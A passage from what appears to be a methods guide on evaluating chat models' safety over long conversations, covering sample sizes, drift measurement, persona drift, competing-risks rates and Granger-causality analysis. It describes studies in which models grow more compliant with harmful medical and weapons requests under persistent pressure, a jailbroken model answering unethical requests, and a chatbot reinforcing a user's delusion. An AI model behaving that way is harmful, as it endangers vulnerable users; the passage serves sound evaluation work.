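The conversations should start from 500 different everyday scenarios, such as planning a birthday or comparing phone contracts, with each scenario used once in each of the first three arms. Conversations that share a scenario would resemble one another, so repeating a few scenarios would be easier but would reduce the effective sample size. If *m* conversations share each scenario and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With *r* = 0.05, the 1,000 conversations in arms 1 and 2 are equivalent to about 950 independent ones, compared with about 290 if they came from only 20 scenarios.

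The evaluator uses arm 4 to estimate *s*, setting the steering so that the topic appears in about 30% of the 200 conversations. People read all 200 in full without seeing the judge's labels. If they find 60 cases and the normal procedure finds 48 of them, the estimate of *s* is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 89%. Arm 5 shows how often the topic appears without steering. If arms 4 and 5 give similar results, the steering has failed or the test can't detect its effect, and a low count in the first three arms means little.

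People also need to read every reply the judge flags, because false flags can outnumber real cases when the true rate is only 1%. The five arms contain 38,000 replies, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per reply would produce only about 38 false flags to read.

If people confirm eight cases in arms 1 and 2 combined, the estimated rate is 8 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 0.8, or 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2%. If they confirm none, the rate for these scenarios is probably below 0.4%. Both calculations treat *s* as exactly 80%, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

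Each arm has too few conversations to reveal modest differences between the simulated users. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 conversations per arm. A large gap, such as ten cases with one simulated user and none with the other, is a reason to reread the ten transcripts for hints that the message check missed.

All the arms should run within a few days of one another, through the same interface that users have. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared their results with Spiral-Bench's from August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By October the balance had reversed, though the model's name had not changed.

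## Measuring drift as a conversation lengthens

*Drift* is a change in a model's behaviour as a conversation lengthens, measured against its behaviour in the first turns. Harm that appears late in a conversation looks like drift, but there are three possible explanations:

- The user pressed harder, so the late messages were more difficult to handle than the early ones.
- The model's behaviour changed although the pressure stayed the same. Only this is drift.
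- Nothing changed, and the model simply had more chances to fail.

A longer conversation is more likely to contain a harmful reply, even if the chance of harm in each reply stays the same. If that chance is 1% and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply among *n* is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Replies | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

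A developer who compared 5-reply conversations with 20-reply ones would see the failure rate rise from 5% to 18% even without drift. To look for drift, an evaluator has to compare how often the twentieth reply is harmful with how often the first reply is.

The comparison should include conversations that have already failed. Suppose one conversation in ten has a 10% chance of harm in every reply and the other nine have none. The rate in first replies is 1%. By the twentieth reply, most of the risky conversations have failed, and the rate among conversations that haven't failed is about 0.15%, even though no conversation became safer. Tests such as CogSafe, which stop at the first unsafe reply, can hide drift in this way.

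### Sending the same message early and late

To hold the pressure constant, an evaluator can send the same message, called a *probe*, at several points in a conversation and compare the replies. One reasonable design is to send it as the user's 1st, 10th, 30th and 100th message, in separate conversations with three kinds of history. In a neutral history, the user makes everyday requests. In a supportive one, they also thank the model, confide in it and agree with it. In a hostile one, they insult it or keep pressing for something it has refused.

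Two probes are worth using. A harmful request tests whether the model becomes easier to persuade. An ordinary question, such as what to cook for a girlfriend who is always on her phone, tests whether the model becomes more likely to suggest reading her messages. For the second probe, the conversation histories must not mention reading her messages, so the hostile user has to press for something unrelated.

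The evaluator should send each probe in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Otherwise the answer to the probe at the 10th message stays in the context and may influence the answer to the probe at the 30th. The histories also need to have about the same number of words, because a model that keeps refusing a hostile user may write much shorter replies.

Let *p*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful reply when the probe is the user's *n*th message. For each history, the evaluator fits

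log [*p*(*n*) ÷ (1 − *p*(*n*))] = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *n*.

The slope *b* is the change in the log odds of harm for each tenfold increase in conversation length, so a slope of zero means no drift. All three histories share the same *a* because nothing comes before the first message. These invented results show how to interpret the slopes.

| History | 1st message | 10th | 30th | 100th | Slope *b* |
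|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Supportive | 2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 6% | 0.57 |
| Hostile | 2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 20% | 1.25 |

Length alone has no effect here, but after a hostile history, the odds of a harmful reply grow 3.5-fold with every tenfold increase in length. An evaluator who tested only hostile conversations might attribute the increase to length alone. The results should include the rate at each point as well as the slope, because a straight line can miss a change that happens early and then stops. Small changes also take a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate requires about 590 conversations at each point.

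Evaluators can also compare answers without harm labels. *SPASM* (2026), a system in which models play characters with set personalities, repeats the same questions to a character as the dialogue goes on. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures its distance from the first answer's embedding. This requires few resources, but a large distance shows only that the answers changed, not that they became harmful. Answers to the same question will also differ a little between fresh conversations, so the evaluator should measure that difference first.

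### Long adversarial conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) tested three open-weight models in much longer conversations than most tests use. Each conversation began with a harmful prompt seeking either specialised medical advice, such as drug doses, or information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

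In the short version, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the classifier labelled every branch up to the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis repeated this with ten random seeds. In the long version, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations of 51 replies for each model and prompt. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Prompt | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
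|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates per reply, so extra chances to fail can't explain the fall. There is also some evidence that the user didn't press harder. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies got worse. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. For example, a classifier might well label "And the next step?" safe even when it asks for the next step in a harmful task.

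The results don't show that length itself made the models less safe, because the study had no neutral or supportive histories for comparison. Most of the drop in safety also came early. On the medical prompt, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points by the sixth reply and only 18 more over the next 45. Once a model has complied, its answer stays in the context and the user keeps asking for more, so many of the unsafe 51st replies may come from conversations that were already unsafe by the sixth.

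The classifier may also account for part of the fall. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial conversation could influence how the classifier labels a reply, and they leave human review to future work.

The long version has 15,000 conversations but only two harmful prompts. With so many conversations, the rates for those two prompts are precise, but other prompts could produce a much smaller fall or none. The user made the harmful request at the start of every conversation, so the study measures how long a model keeps refusing, not whether it becomes more likely to introduce a harmful topic.

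### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI had described a similar problem in ChatGPT a year earlier. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in August, the month the Raine family sued, it wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no rates, but its statement is good evidence that the problem occurred in real use, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

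OpenAI later reported improvement, with one setback. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still failed.

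The August 2026 results in *GPT-5.6* (2026) were a setback. OpenAI used simulated users to hold long, difficult conversations with its models and scored every reply. On self-harm, 96.7% of replies from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The share of replies that broke the policies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users.

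A per-reply score can make long conversations look safer than they are. If failures were independent, about 29% of ten-reply conversations with the older model would contain at least one violation, as would about 65% with the newer one. The real shares are probably lower because failures tend to cluster in the same conversations. The score also averages early and late replies, so it doesn't show whether failures become more common as a conversation lengthens. OpenAI could measure this drift with the same data by reporting the score for each position in the conversation.

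The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This is encouraging about resistance to deliberate attacks, but it is not evidence about long conversations with users who want nothing harmful.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

Developers train a chat model to behave like a helpful assistant, and the system prompt may give it a more specific character. *Persona drift* is a gradual move away from either role. Researchers can look for it in what the model writes or in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Evaluators can also use activations to steer a model.

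Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift from activations in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average when the model behaved normally, which gave a direction **v**, the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation **h** onto **v**, and a lower value means that the model is further from its usual persona.

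Simulated users then held conversations of up to 15 exchanges with each model. The models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same for all three models and for three different simulated users. A developer who tested only coding conversations of this length would therefore miss most of the drift.

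The user's messages may cause some of this movement. A statistical model given only the user's latest message could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. If so, a model may seem to drift in a therapy-like conversation because the user's messages become more emotional. But a late message also reflects the conversation that led to it, so this analysis can't fully separate the effect of the message from the effect of the earlier conversation. Sending the same late message in a new conversation would be a better test.

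Drift can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who deals in inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to the normal range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

Distance from the assistant persona is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first message and sent a harmful request in the second. The model's position relative to the assistant persona after the first message correlated with the rate of harmful replies at *r* = 0.39 to 0.52, so it explains about 15% to 27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. Since the researchers assigned these roles, the correlation may differ for drift that develops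 over a long conversation.

There is stronger evidence that the position affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues stopped it from falling below a set level, harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on ability tests did not drop. An evaluator with access to a model's activations could use the position to choose which long conversations to read, but should still label the replies directly.

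Drift does appear in much longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations, in sessions where the model works through a programming task in many small steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models described themselves, so they are not evidence that the models became more harmful. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens (word fragments) before the test question moved every model back towards its usual manner.

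Researchers don't agree on the cause of drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that the model's attention to the system prompt fades as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, may make the problem worse. In the probe test, fading attention should produce drift after any long history, while sycophancy should produce more drift when the user has been pushing in a particular direction.

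### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. If it kept growing instead, even a 30-message test would badly underestimate the harm in a conversation of several hundred messages. In one of their experiments, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the instructions pushed them to be more informal. In another, models played customers who wanted to exchange a purchase or book a flight.

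At each turn, Dongre and colleagues compared the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 gave to every possible next token. They summarised the difference as a divergence *D<sub>t</sub>*, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It went up and down but did not grow steadily. They then fitted the equation

*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *D<sub>t</sub>* = *a* + *bD<sub>t</sub>*

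and took a negative *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at −*a* ÷ *b*. For Llama 3.1 8B in the bullet-point task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4.

A negative *b* is weak evidence for such a force. If *D* varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and *b* would be about −1 even with nothing pulling the model back. The estimates without reminders range from −0.96 to −1.43. Even a slowly rising *D* can give a negative *b* if it is noisy enough, and eight turns provide only seven changes to fit. The experiments show that drift wasn't large or steady over a few turns, but they don't show what happens by the hundredth message.

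Dongre and colleagues also found that restating the goal at two points reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the bullet-point task, however, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. These experiments measured how well models kept to a task, not whether they became harmful, so they don't contradict the decline that Salmani and Lewis found. But they suggest that in long tests, the model simulating the user can drift too, and may need reminders not to raise the harmful topic.

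### Conversations between two models

When two models talk to each other, a harmful topic has to come from one of the models or from the researchers' prompts. If both speakers are copies of one model, the evaluator doesn't need to work out which one is responsible. Drift can be quick in this setting. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, in which Llama 2 70B talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds.

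The largest count of new harmful language in such conversations comes from a study from Bangladesh, *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026). The study paired five models for 3,110 debates in Bangla, each 16 turns long and starting from one of 53 derogatory expressions. Slurs that were not in the prompt appeared in 0.68% of the debates, or about 21 of them, for a total of 57 new slurs.

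The starting expression limits what can be inferred from that rate. The researchers told each model that the other had directed the expression at it, and their prompt described the model as an outspoken, strong-willed debater. The prompt therefore introduced derogatory language in all 3,110 debates, and a model introduced the topic in the 21 debates only if the topic is defined as a particular slur that the prompt did not contain. The study does not measure how often models start using slurs in a conversation that contained none. The rate in such conversations is probably lower, since these models had been provoked, but the study has no debates on neutral topics to confirm this.

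The debate format may have had its own effect. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Baltaji and colleagues (2024) found that instructions to debate made models' personas less stable. The starting expression also mattered, since three of the 53 led to 43 of the 57 new slurs.

The published counts also don't show which model introduced each slur. Habib and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the most, with 37. But the counts for the five models add up to 114, twice the total number of slurs, so each slur seems to have been counted once for each model in the debate. The results also don't show whether new slurs became more common towards the end of a debate, which a measurement of drift would require.

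A better test would give two models an ordinary task, such as planning a party, with no insults in the prompts. The evaluator would record which model wrote each new slur and at which turn, pair each model with a copy of itself as well as with the others, and swap which one speaks first. The evaluator would still need to check the results against conversations with people, because people change the subject and stop when they get bored.

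## Computing rates that can be compared

The share of harmful conversations in which the model introduced the harmful topic is a misleading way to compare two models, because it also depends on how often users introduce such topics.

Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 ten-exchange conversations with their own users, and we count who introduces the topic of secretly reading a partner's messages. Each model introduces it in 20 conversations. Model A's users introduce it in 300, and model B's users in 20.

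| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model introduced the topic | 20 | 20 |
| Conversations in which the user introduced it | 300 | 20 |
| Model's share of all introductions | 6% | 50% |
| Model turns before any introduction | 7,000 | 9,700 |
| Model introductions per 1,000 of these turns | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Model B's share makes it look eight times as bad as model A, but each model introduced the topic in 20 conversations, and the difference in share comes entirely from the users.

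The last two rows account for how many opportunities each model had to introduce the topic. A model can introduce a topic only while nobody has mentioned it, so a model turn counts as an opportunity only if the topic had not appeared before that turn. Many of model A's users raised the topic in their first message, so the model had no chance to introduce it. Model A therefore made its 20 introductions in fewer opportunities, and the ranking reverses.

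With twenty introductions per model, the evaluator can't be confident in the new ranking. Model A's rate is 1.4 times model B's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the evaluator would need about 150 introductions per model, or more than 7,000 conversations with each.

Published research also uses shares. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) read 500 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a free website where people tried out language models. Each conversation had at least one toxic message, and they looked for what had triggered the most toxic one. They found that users had demanded or provoked most of the toxic content, and concluded that strict regulation of language models does not seem necessary, assuming that users don't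 intentionally abuse them.

The finding about triggers is plausible, but the conclusion about regulation doesn't follow from it. The sample contains only toxic conversations, so it doesn't show how many chances the models had to produce toxic content unprompted. If many visitors came to the site for toxic content, users would trigger most of it even if the models often produced it unprompted for everyone else. The most toxic message in a conversation may also come long after the first toxic one.

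### Competing risks

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a relapse. A *competing risk* is an event that prevents the event of interest from happening, as *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) explains. For example, someone who dies in a car crash can no longer die of heart disease. In a conversation, introduction by the user and by the model are competing risks, because once one of them has introduced the topic, the other no longer can.

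Researchers already apply survival analysis to language models, but usually with only one type of event. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) measures the time until a conversation's safety score first falls below a set level, within ten turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures the time until a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, within eight rounds. An evaluator studying introductions has to record two types of event.

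Let *T* be the turn in which the topic first appears and *J* the party that introduced it, either the user (U) or the model (M). The model's rate at turn *t*, known as its *cause-specific hazard*, is

*h<sub>M</sub>*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* and *J* = M | *T* ≥ *t*).

This is the model's chance of introducing the topic at turn *t*, given that nobody has done so earlier. The evaluator estimates it by dividing the number of model introductions at turn *t* by the number of conversations that reach turn *t* without the topic. The user's rate, *h<sub>U</sub>*(*t*), has the same form. Because the parties take turns, one of the two rates is zero at each turn. Dividing the model's total introductions by its total eligible turns across the whole test gives an overall rate, such as model A's 2.9 per 1,000.

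The probability that nobody has introduced the topic by the end of turn *t* is

*S*(*t*) = [1 − *h<sub>U</sub>*(1) − *h<sub>M</sub>*(1)] × … × [1 − *h<sub>U</sub>*(*t*) − *h<sub>M</sub>*(*t*)].

The model's *cumulative incidence* is the probability that it has introduced the topic by turn *t*:

*F<sub>M</sub>*(*t*) = *S*(0) *h<sub>M</sub>*(1) + *S*(1) *h<sub>M</sub>*(2) + … + *S*(*t* − 1) *h<sub>M</sub>*(*t*), where *S*(0) = 1.

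Each term is the chance that the topic is still absent, multiplied by the chance that the model introduces it at the next turn.

These formulas follow *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (Meir and Gorfine, 2023). Meir and Gorfine developed their method to study how long patients stay in intensive care, where the competing events include discharge and death. Most survival software assumes that time is continuous, but a conversation advances in whole turns, and many introductions happen at the same turn. Continuous-time methods can give biased results for such data. In one earlier study that Meir and Gorfine cite, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 66% of the time.

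### Why to report both measures

In the example, cumulative incidence by the tenth exchange is 2% for both models, because each introduced the topic in 20 of its 1,000 conversations. Model B looks worse by share, model A looks worse by rate, and the two are equal by cumulative incidence. Cumulative incidence is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how many conversations are affected among its current users. The rate is better for comparing the models themselves, because it includes only the turns in which a model could have introduced the topic.

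The two measures can differ a lot. If a model has a 1% chance of introducing the topic in each eligible turn and its users never introduce it, the model will introduce it in 9.6% of ten-exchange conversations. If its users have a 10% chance of introducing the topic in each of their own turns, the same model will introduce it in only 5.7% of conversations. The model looks safer in the second case because its users often introduce the topic before it does.

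The same effect can make a harmless change look harmful. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) describes an imaginary trial of a treatment that halves the rate of death from one disease and does not change the rate from other causes. Other causes would eventually account for 50% of deaths in the treated group, compared with 33% in the untreated group, because patients who survive the disease must die of something else. Similarly, if a developer adds a notice that discourages users from raising a topic, the model may introduce it in more conversations even though the model has not changed.

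A common mistake is to treat conversations in which the user introduced the topic as if they had ended early, and then apply the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way of estimating the time until a single event. For the model whose users often raise the topic, this would give 9.6% instead of the true 5.7%. The higher figure estimates what would happen if users never raised the topic, but only if the conversations in which they did would otherwise have gone like the rest. Koller and colleagues point out that the data can't confirm this assumption and that it is often unrealistic.

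For these reasons, Latouche, Allignol and colleagues (2013), in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards*, recommend reporting the rates and cumulative incidences for every competing event side by side. In their example, leukaemia patients received a standard or a milder treatment before a transplant. The milder treatment was associated with half the rate of treatment-related death but a 56% higher rate of relapse. On a measure based on cumulative incidence, the increase in relapse was 83%. Fewer early deaths left more patients who could relapse, so a doctor who looked only at cumulative incidence would overestimate the effect on the rate of relapse.

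### Comparing models with different users

The rate removes one effect of the users but not all of them. Two models' rates can be compared fairly only if, at each turn, their conversations still free of the topic are similar in everything that affects the chance of an introduction, except for differences the models caused. The most obvious concern is the subject of the conversation, because a model has far more reason to mention a partner's phone when the user is complaining about a relationship than when the user wants a recipe.

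Suppose the evaluator divides the example by subject.

| Subject | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 16 introductions in 4,000 turns (4.0 per 1,000) | 11 in 2,700 turns (4.1 per 1,000) |
| Everything else | 4 in 3,000 turns (1.3 per 1,000) | 9 in 7,000 turns (1.3 per 1,000) |
| All conversations | 20 in 7,000 turns (2.9 per 1,000) | 20 in 9,700 turns (2.1 per 1,000) |

The models behave almost identically within each subject. Model A's overall rate is higher only because more of its eligible turns come from conversations about relationships. The evaluator can weight the subjects equally for both models, which gives about 2.7 per 1,000 for each. This weighting corrects only for differences the evaluator has recorded. If model A's users are also more jealous, comparing by subject won't remove that effect.

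If a model is most likely to introduce a topic late in a conversation, it will have a lower overall rate with users who leave after two exchanges. The evaluator should therefore also compare rates from similar points in the conversation.

The calculation also assumes that conversations that end at a given turn were as likely to lead to an introduction as those that continue. This assumption can fail with real users. If a model makes unpleasant hints, people may leave before it names the topic, which makes its rate look lower. Tests with a fixed number of exchanges avoid this problem.

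The benign-user conversations described earlier avoid most of these problems, because every model gets the same scenarios and the user never raises the topic. They measure what *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) calls the risk "under elimination of competing events", here the chance that the model would introduce the topic if users never did. But the result depends on how the evaluator eliminates the user's introductions. Koller and colleagues give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new drug prevented these deaths, other death rates would stay the same, but if people stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. In a conversation test, a simulated user who is curious about a partner's phone but is told not to mention it will probably give the model more openings than one who isn't curious. Evaluators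 should therefore report the simulated user's instructions along with the rate.

### Separating a model's users from its behaviour

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) show how much the users can matter in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* They studied 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, from the same collection that Schneider and colleagues used. The user is the hostile party in this study, so the results don't measure harm that a model starts, but the design carries over.

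The share of conversations in which the user harassed the model ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a thirteenfold difference. To find out whether some models provoked more hostility, Zeng and colleagues separated the user's first message, which the model couldn't have provoked, from later messages.

| User's message | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
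| First message | 0.20% | 7.03% | 35.8 |
| Messages after a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 6.7 |

The rates differ much more in first messages than in later ones, so most of the difference between the models comes from which users each one attracts. The ratio of 35.8 is imprecise because the lowest rate is based on only six flagged messages. When Zeng and colleagues removed duplicate opening messages, the ratio fell to 15.4, which is still more than twice the ratio for later messages.

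Even the 6.7-fold difference may partly reflect differences between the models' users. People who harassed a model in one message were much more likely to do so in the next, so a model that attracts hostile users will also receive more hostility later. An evaluator can reduce this effect by counting a later message only if the user has not been hostile before, as in the competing-risks calculation.

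The meaning of "hostility" is less certain. Zeng and colleagues used two detectors, a list of hostile word patterns and OpenAI's moderation tool. Across about 1.5 million user messages, the detectors agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12. The word list flagged 31,755 messages and the moderation tool flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate, but they overlapped on only 3,240 messages.

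The comparison of first and later messages relies only on the moderation tool. A judge model's checks on samples of the flagged messages imply that only about 13% were aimed at the AI model the user was talking to. Many of the others asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes. Because the comparison mainly describes people who asked for harmful content, it is more relevant to users introducing harmful topics than the word "hostility" suggests.

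The conversations date from April to August 2023, and many of the visitors were deliberately testing the models, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current products.

Zeng and colleagues also found a relationship that reversed when they compared whole models. Within conversations, the word list flagged 3.16% of user messages that followed an apology from the model, compared with 1.66% of those that followed other replies. But models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. An evaluator with only one average per model might conclude that apologies calm people down. Neither pattern shows what apologies cause, but together they show that comparing models can give the opposite result from comparing messages within conversations.

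To apply this design to harmful topics, an evaluator should report cases where users introduced the topic in their first message separately from cases where they introduced it later. If 300 of model A's users introduced the topic, 270 of them in their first message, the model could have prompted at most the other 30, so the evaluator should check those 30 conversations for hints from the model.

### What a results table should contain

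The introduction rates do not show what happens after a topic comes up. A competing-risks analysis stops at the first event. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) compares it with a *multi-state model*, which also follows each case through later events. Here, a conversation moves from having no harmful topic to having one introduced by either the user or the model, and may then escalate. For each kind of introduction, the evaluator divides the number of escalations by the model by the number of model turns between the introduction and the first escalation by either party. The evaluator leaves out conversations in which the introduction was already at the top of the severity scale.

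Conversations with the same user tend to resemble one another, as do conversations that share a scenario. The evaluator should therefore *cluster* the confidence intervals by user, treating each user's conversations as a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage.

For an introduction rate *r*, let *d<sub>c</sub>* be the number of model introductions in user *c*'s conversations, *n<sub>c</sub>* the number of eligible model turns in them, and *N* the total number of eligible turns. The clustered standard error is approximately

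√[Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (*d<sub>c</sub>* − *r n<sub>c</sub>*)²] ÷ *N*.

If one user with 25 conversations accounted for 10 of model A's 20 introductions, the standard error would rise from about 0.6 to 1.4 per 1,000 turns. The dataset Zeng and colleagues used has no user identifiers, so they couldn't adjust for this. The adjustment may well have mattered, because 37% of their flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones.

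When both models answer the same scripts, Miller recommends comparing their results script by script, which usually makes the estimated difference more precise. The gain in precision may be small if the models rarely introduce harmful topics, unless the same scripts tend to cause these introductions in both models.

The table below gives the minimum for the invented example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each conversation comes from a different user, so clustering makes almost no difference here.

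| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Secretly reading a partner's messages | Same |
| What counts as an introduction | First explicit mention, excluding protective mentions | Same |
| Conversations / users | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Model introductions / eligible model turns | 20 / 7,000 | 20 / 9,700 |
| Model's rate per 1,000 turns | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.1 (1.3 to 3.2) |
| User introductions / eligible user turns | 300 / 7,300 | 20 / 9,720 |
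| User's rate per 1,000 turns | 41 (37 to 46) | 2.1 (1.3 to 3.2) |
| Model introduced the topic by exchange 10 | 2% (1% to 3%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| User introduced the topic by exchange 10 | 30% (27% to 33%) | 2% (1% to 3%) |
| Model escalations after a user introduction / model turns | 60 / 2,500 | 4 / 140 |
| Rate per 1,000 turns | 24 (18 to 31) | 29 (8 to 73) |
| Model escalations after its own introduction / model turns | 8 / 80 | 2 / 130 |
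| Rate per 1,000 turns | 100 (43 to 197) | 15 (2 to 56) |

There are slightly more eligible user turns than eligible model turns because when a user introduces the topic, that turn counts as eligible but the model's reply does not. The evaluator should state how the labels were checked and whether the totals were corrected for labelling error.

The most worrying figure in this table is model A's escalation rate after it introduces a harmful topic itself, which is about four times its rate after a user introduces one. This figure is based on only eight escalations, so the evaluator should read those eight conversations before drawing any conclusion about the model.

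## Estimating each party's influence from conversation logs

Suppose a user mentions once that the number 47 keeps turning up on licence plates. The chatbot calls this a pattern worth following and repeatedly brings up the number over the next hundred turns, while the user mostly asks what it means. Recording that the user introduced the idea gives almost no information about who kept it going, and the severity scale does not account for repetition.

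An evaluator can learn more by using the whole log to estimate how much more likely one party is to send a certain kind of message after the other sends one, and how long the effect lasts. Mehta and colleagues did this for delusional statements, using 19 people's logs, which Moore's team had collected and labelled. Their approach relies on Granger causality, an idea from economics.

### Granger causality

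One series of events *Granger-causes* another if adding its past to the rest of the record, including the other series' own past, improves predictions of the other series. The economist Clive Granger proposed this idea in 1969. For a chat log, the evaluator first uses the user's earlier messages to predict whether their next message will be delusional, then adds the chatbot's earlier messages. If the predictions improve, the chatbot's messages Granger-cause the user's.

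This is better evidence than a simple correlation. A user who writes delusional messages all day will often write one just after a delusional reply by coincidence, and accounting for the user's earlier messages removes some of that coincidence. The order of events also matters, since a later message can't have caused an earlier one.

However, Granger causality is about prediction, and one thing can predict another without affecting it. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If nobody records breathing, heart rate may seem to drive blood pressure even if changing heart rate wouldn't change blood pressure. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, a memoir of the economist, point out that adding another variable to the analysis can reverse its conclusion.

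The method can also miss real influence. If a chatbot agreed with every delusional message and with nothing else, its replies would match the user's previous messages exactly and add nothing to the prediction. The test would detect no influence, even if the user continued because of the constant agreement.

### The four pathways

Mehta and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a delusional message can make later ones more likely.

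| Pathway | Symbol | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | *HC* | Belief mirroring |
| Chatbot to user | *CH* | Belief reinforcement |
| User to the same user | *HH* | Belief entrenchment |
| Chatbot to itself | *CC* | Self-consistency maintenance |

Each pathway has a running score, the *latent state*, which jumps when a delusional message arrives and then decays. Two scores feed into the prediction for the user's next message, and the other two into the prediction for the chatbot's. Within one conversation, the equations are

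η<sub>*H,t*</sub> = α<sub>*H*</sub> + β<sub>*CH*</sub> *z*<sub>*CH,t*</sub> + β<sub>*HH*</sub> *z*<sub>*HH,t*</sub>

η<sub>*C,t*</sub> = α<sub>*C*</sub> + β<sub>*HC*</sub> *z*<sub>*HC,t*</sub> + β<sub>*CC*</sub> *z*<sub>*CC,t*</sub>

and each latent state follows

*z<sub>m,t</sub>* = *e*<sup>−λ<sub>*m*</sub></sup> (*z*<sub>*m,t*−1</sub> + *u<sub>m,t</sub>*).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *H* is the user (the human) and *C* is the chatbot. In a pair of letters, the source of the influence comes first, and *m* stands for any of the four pairs.
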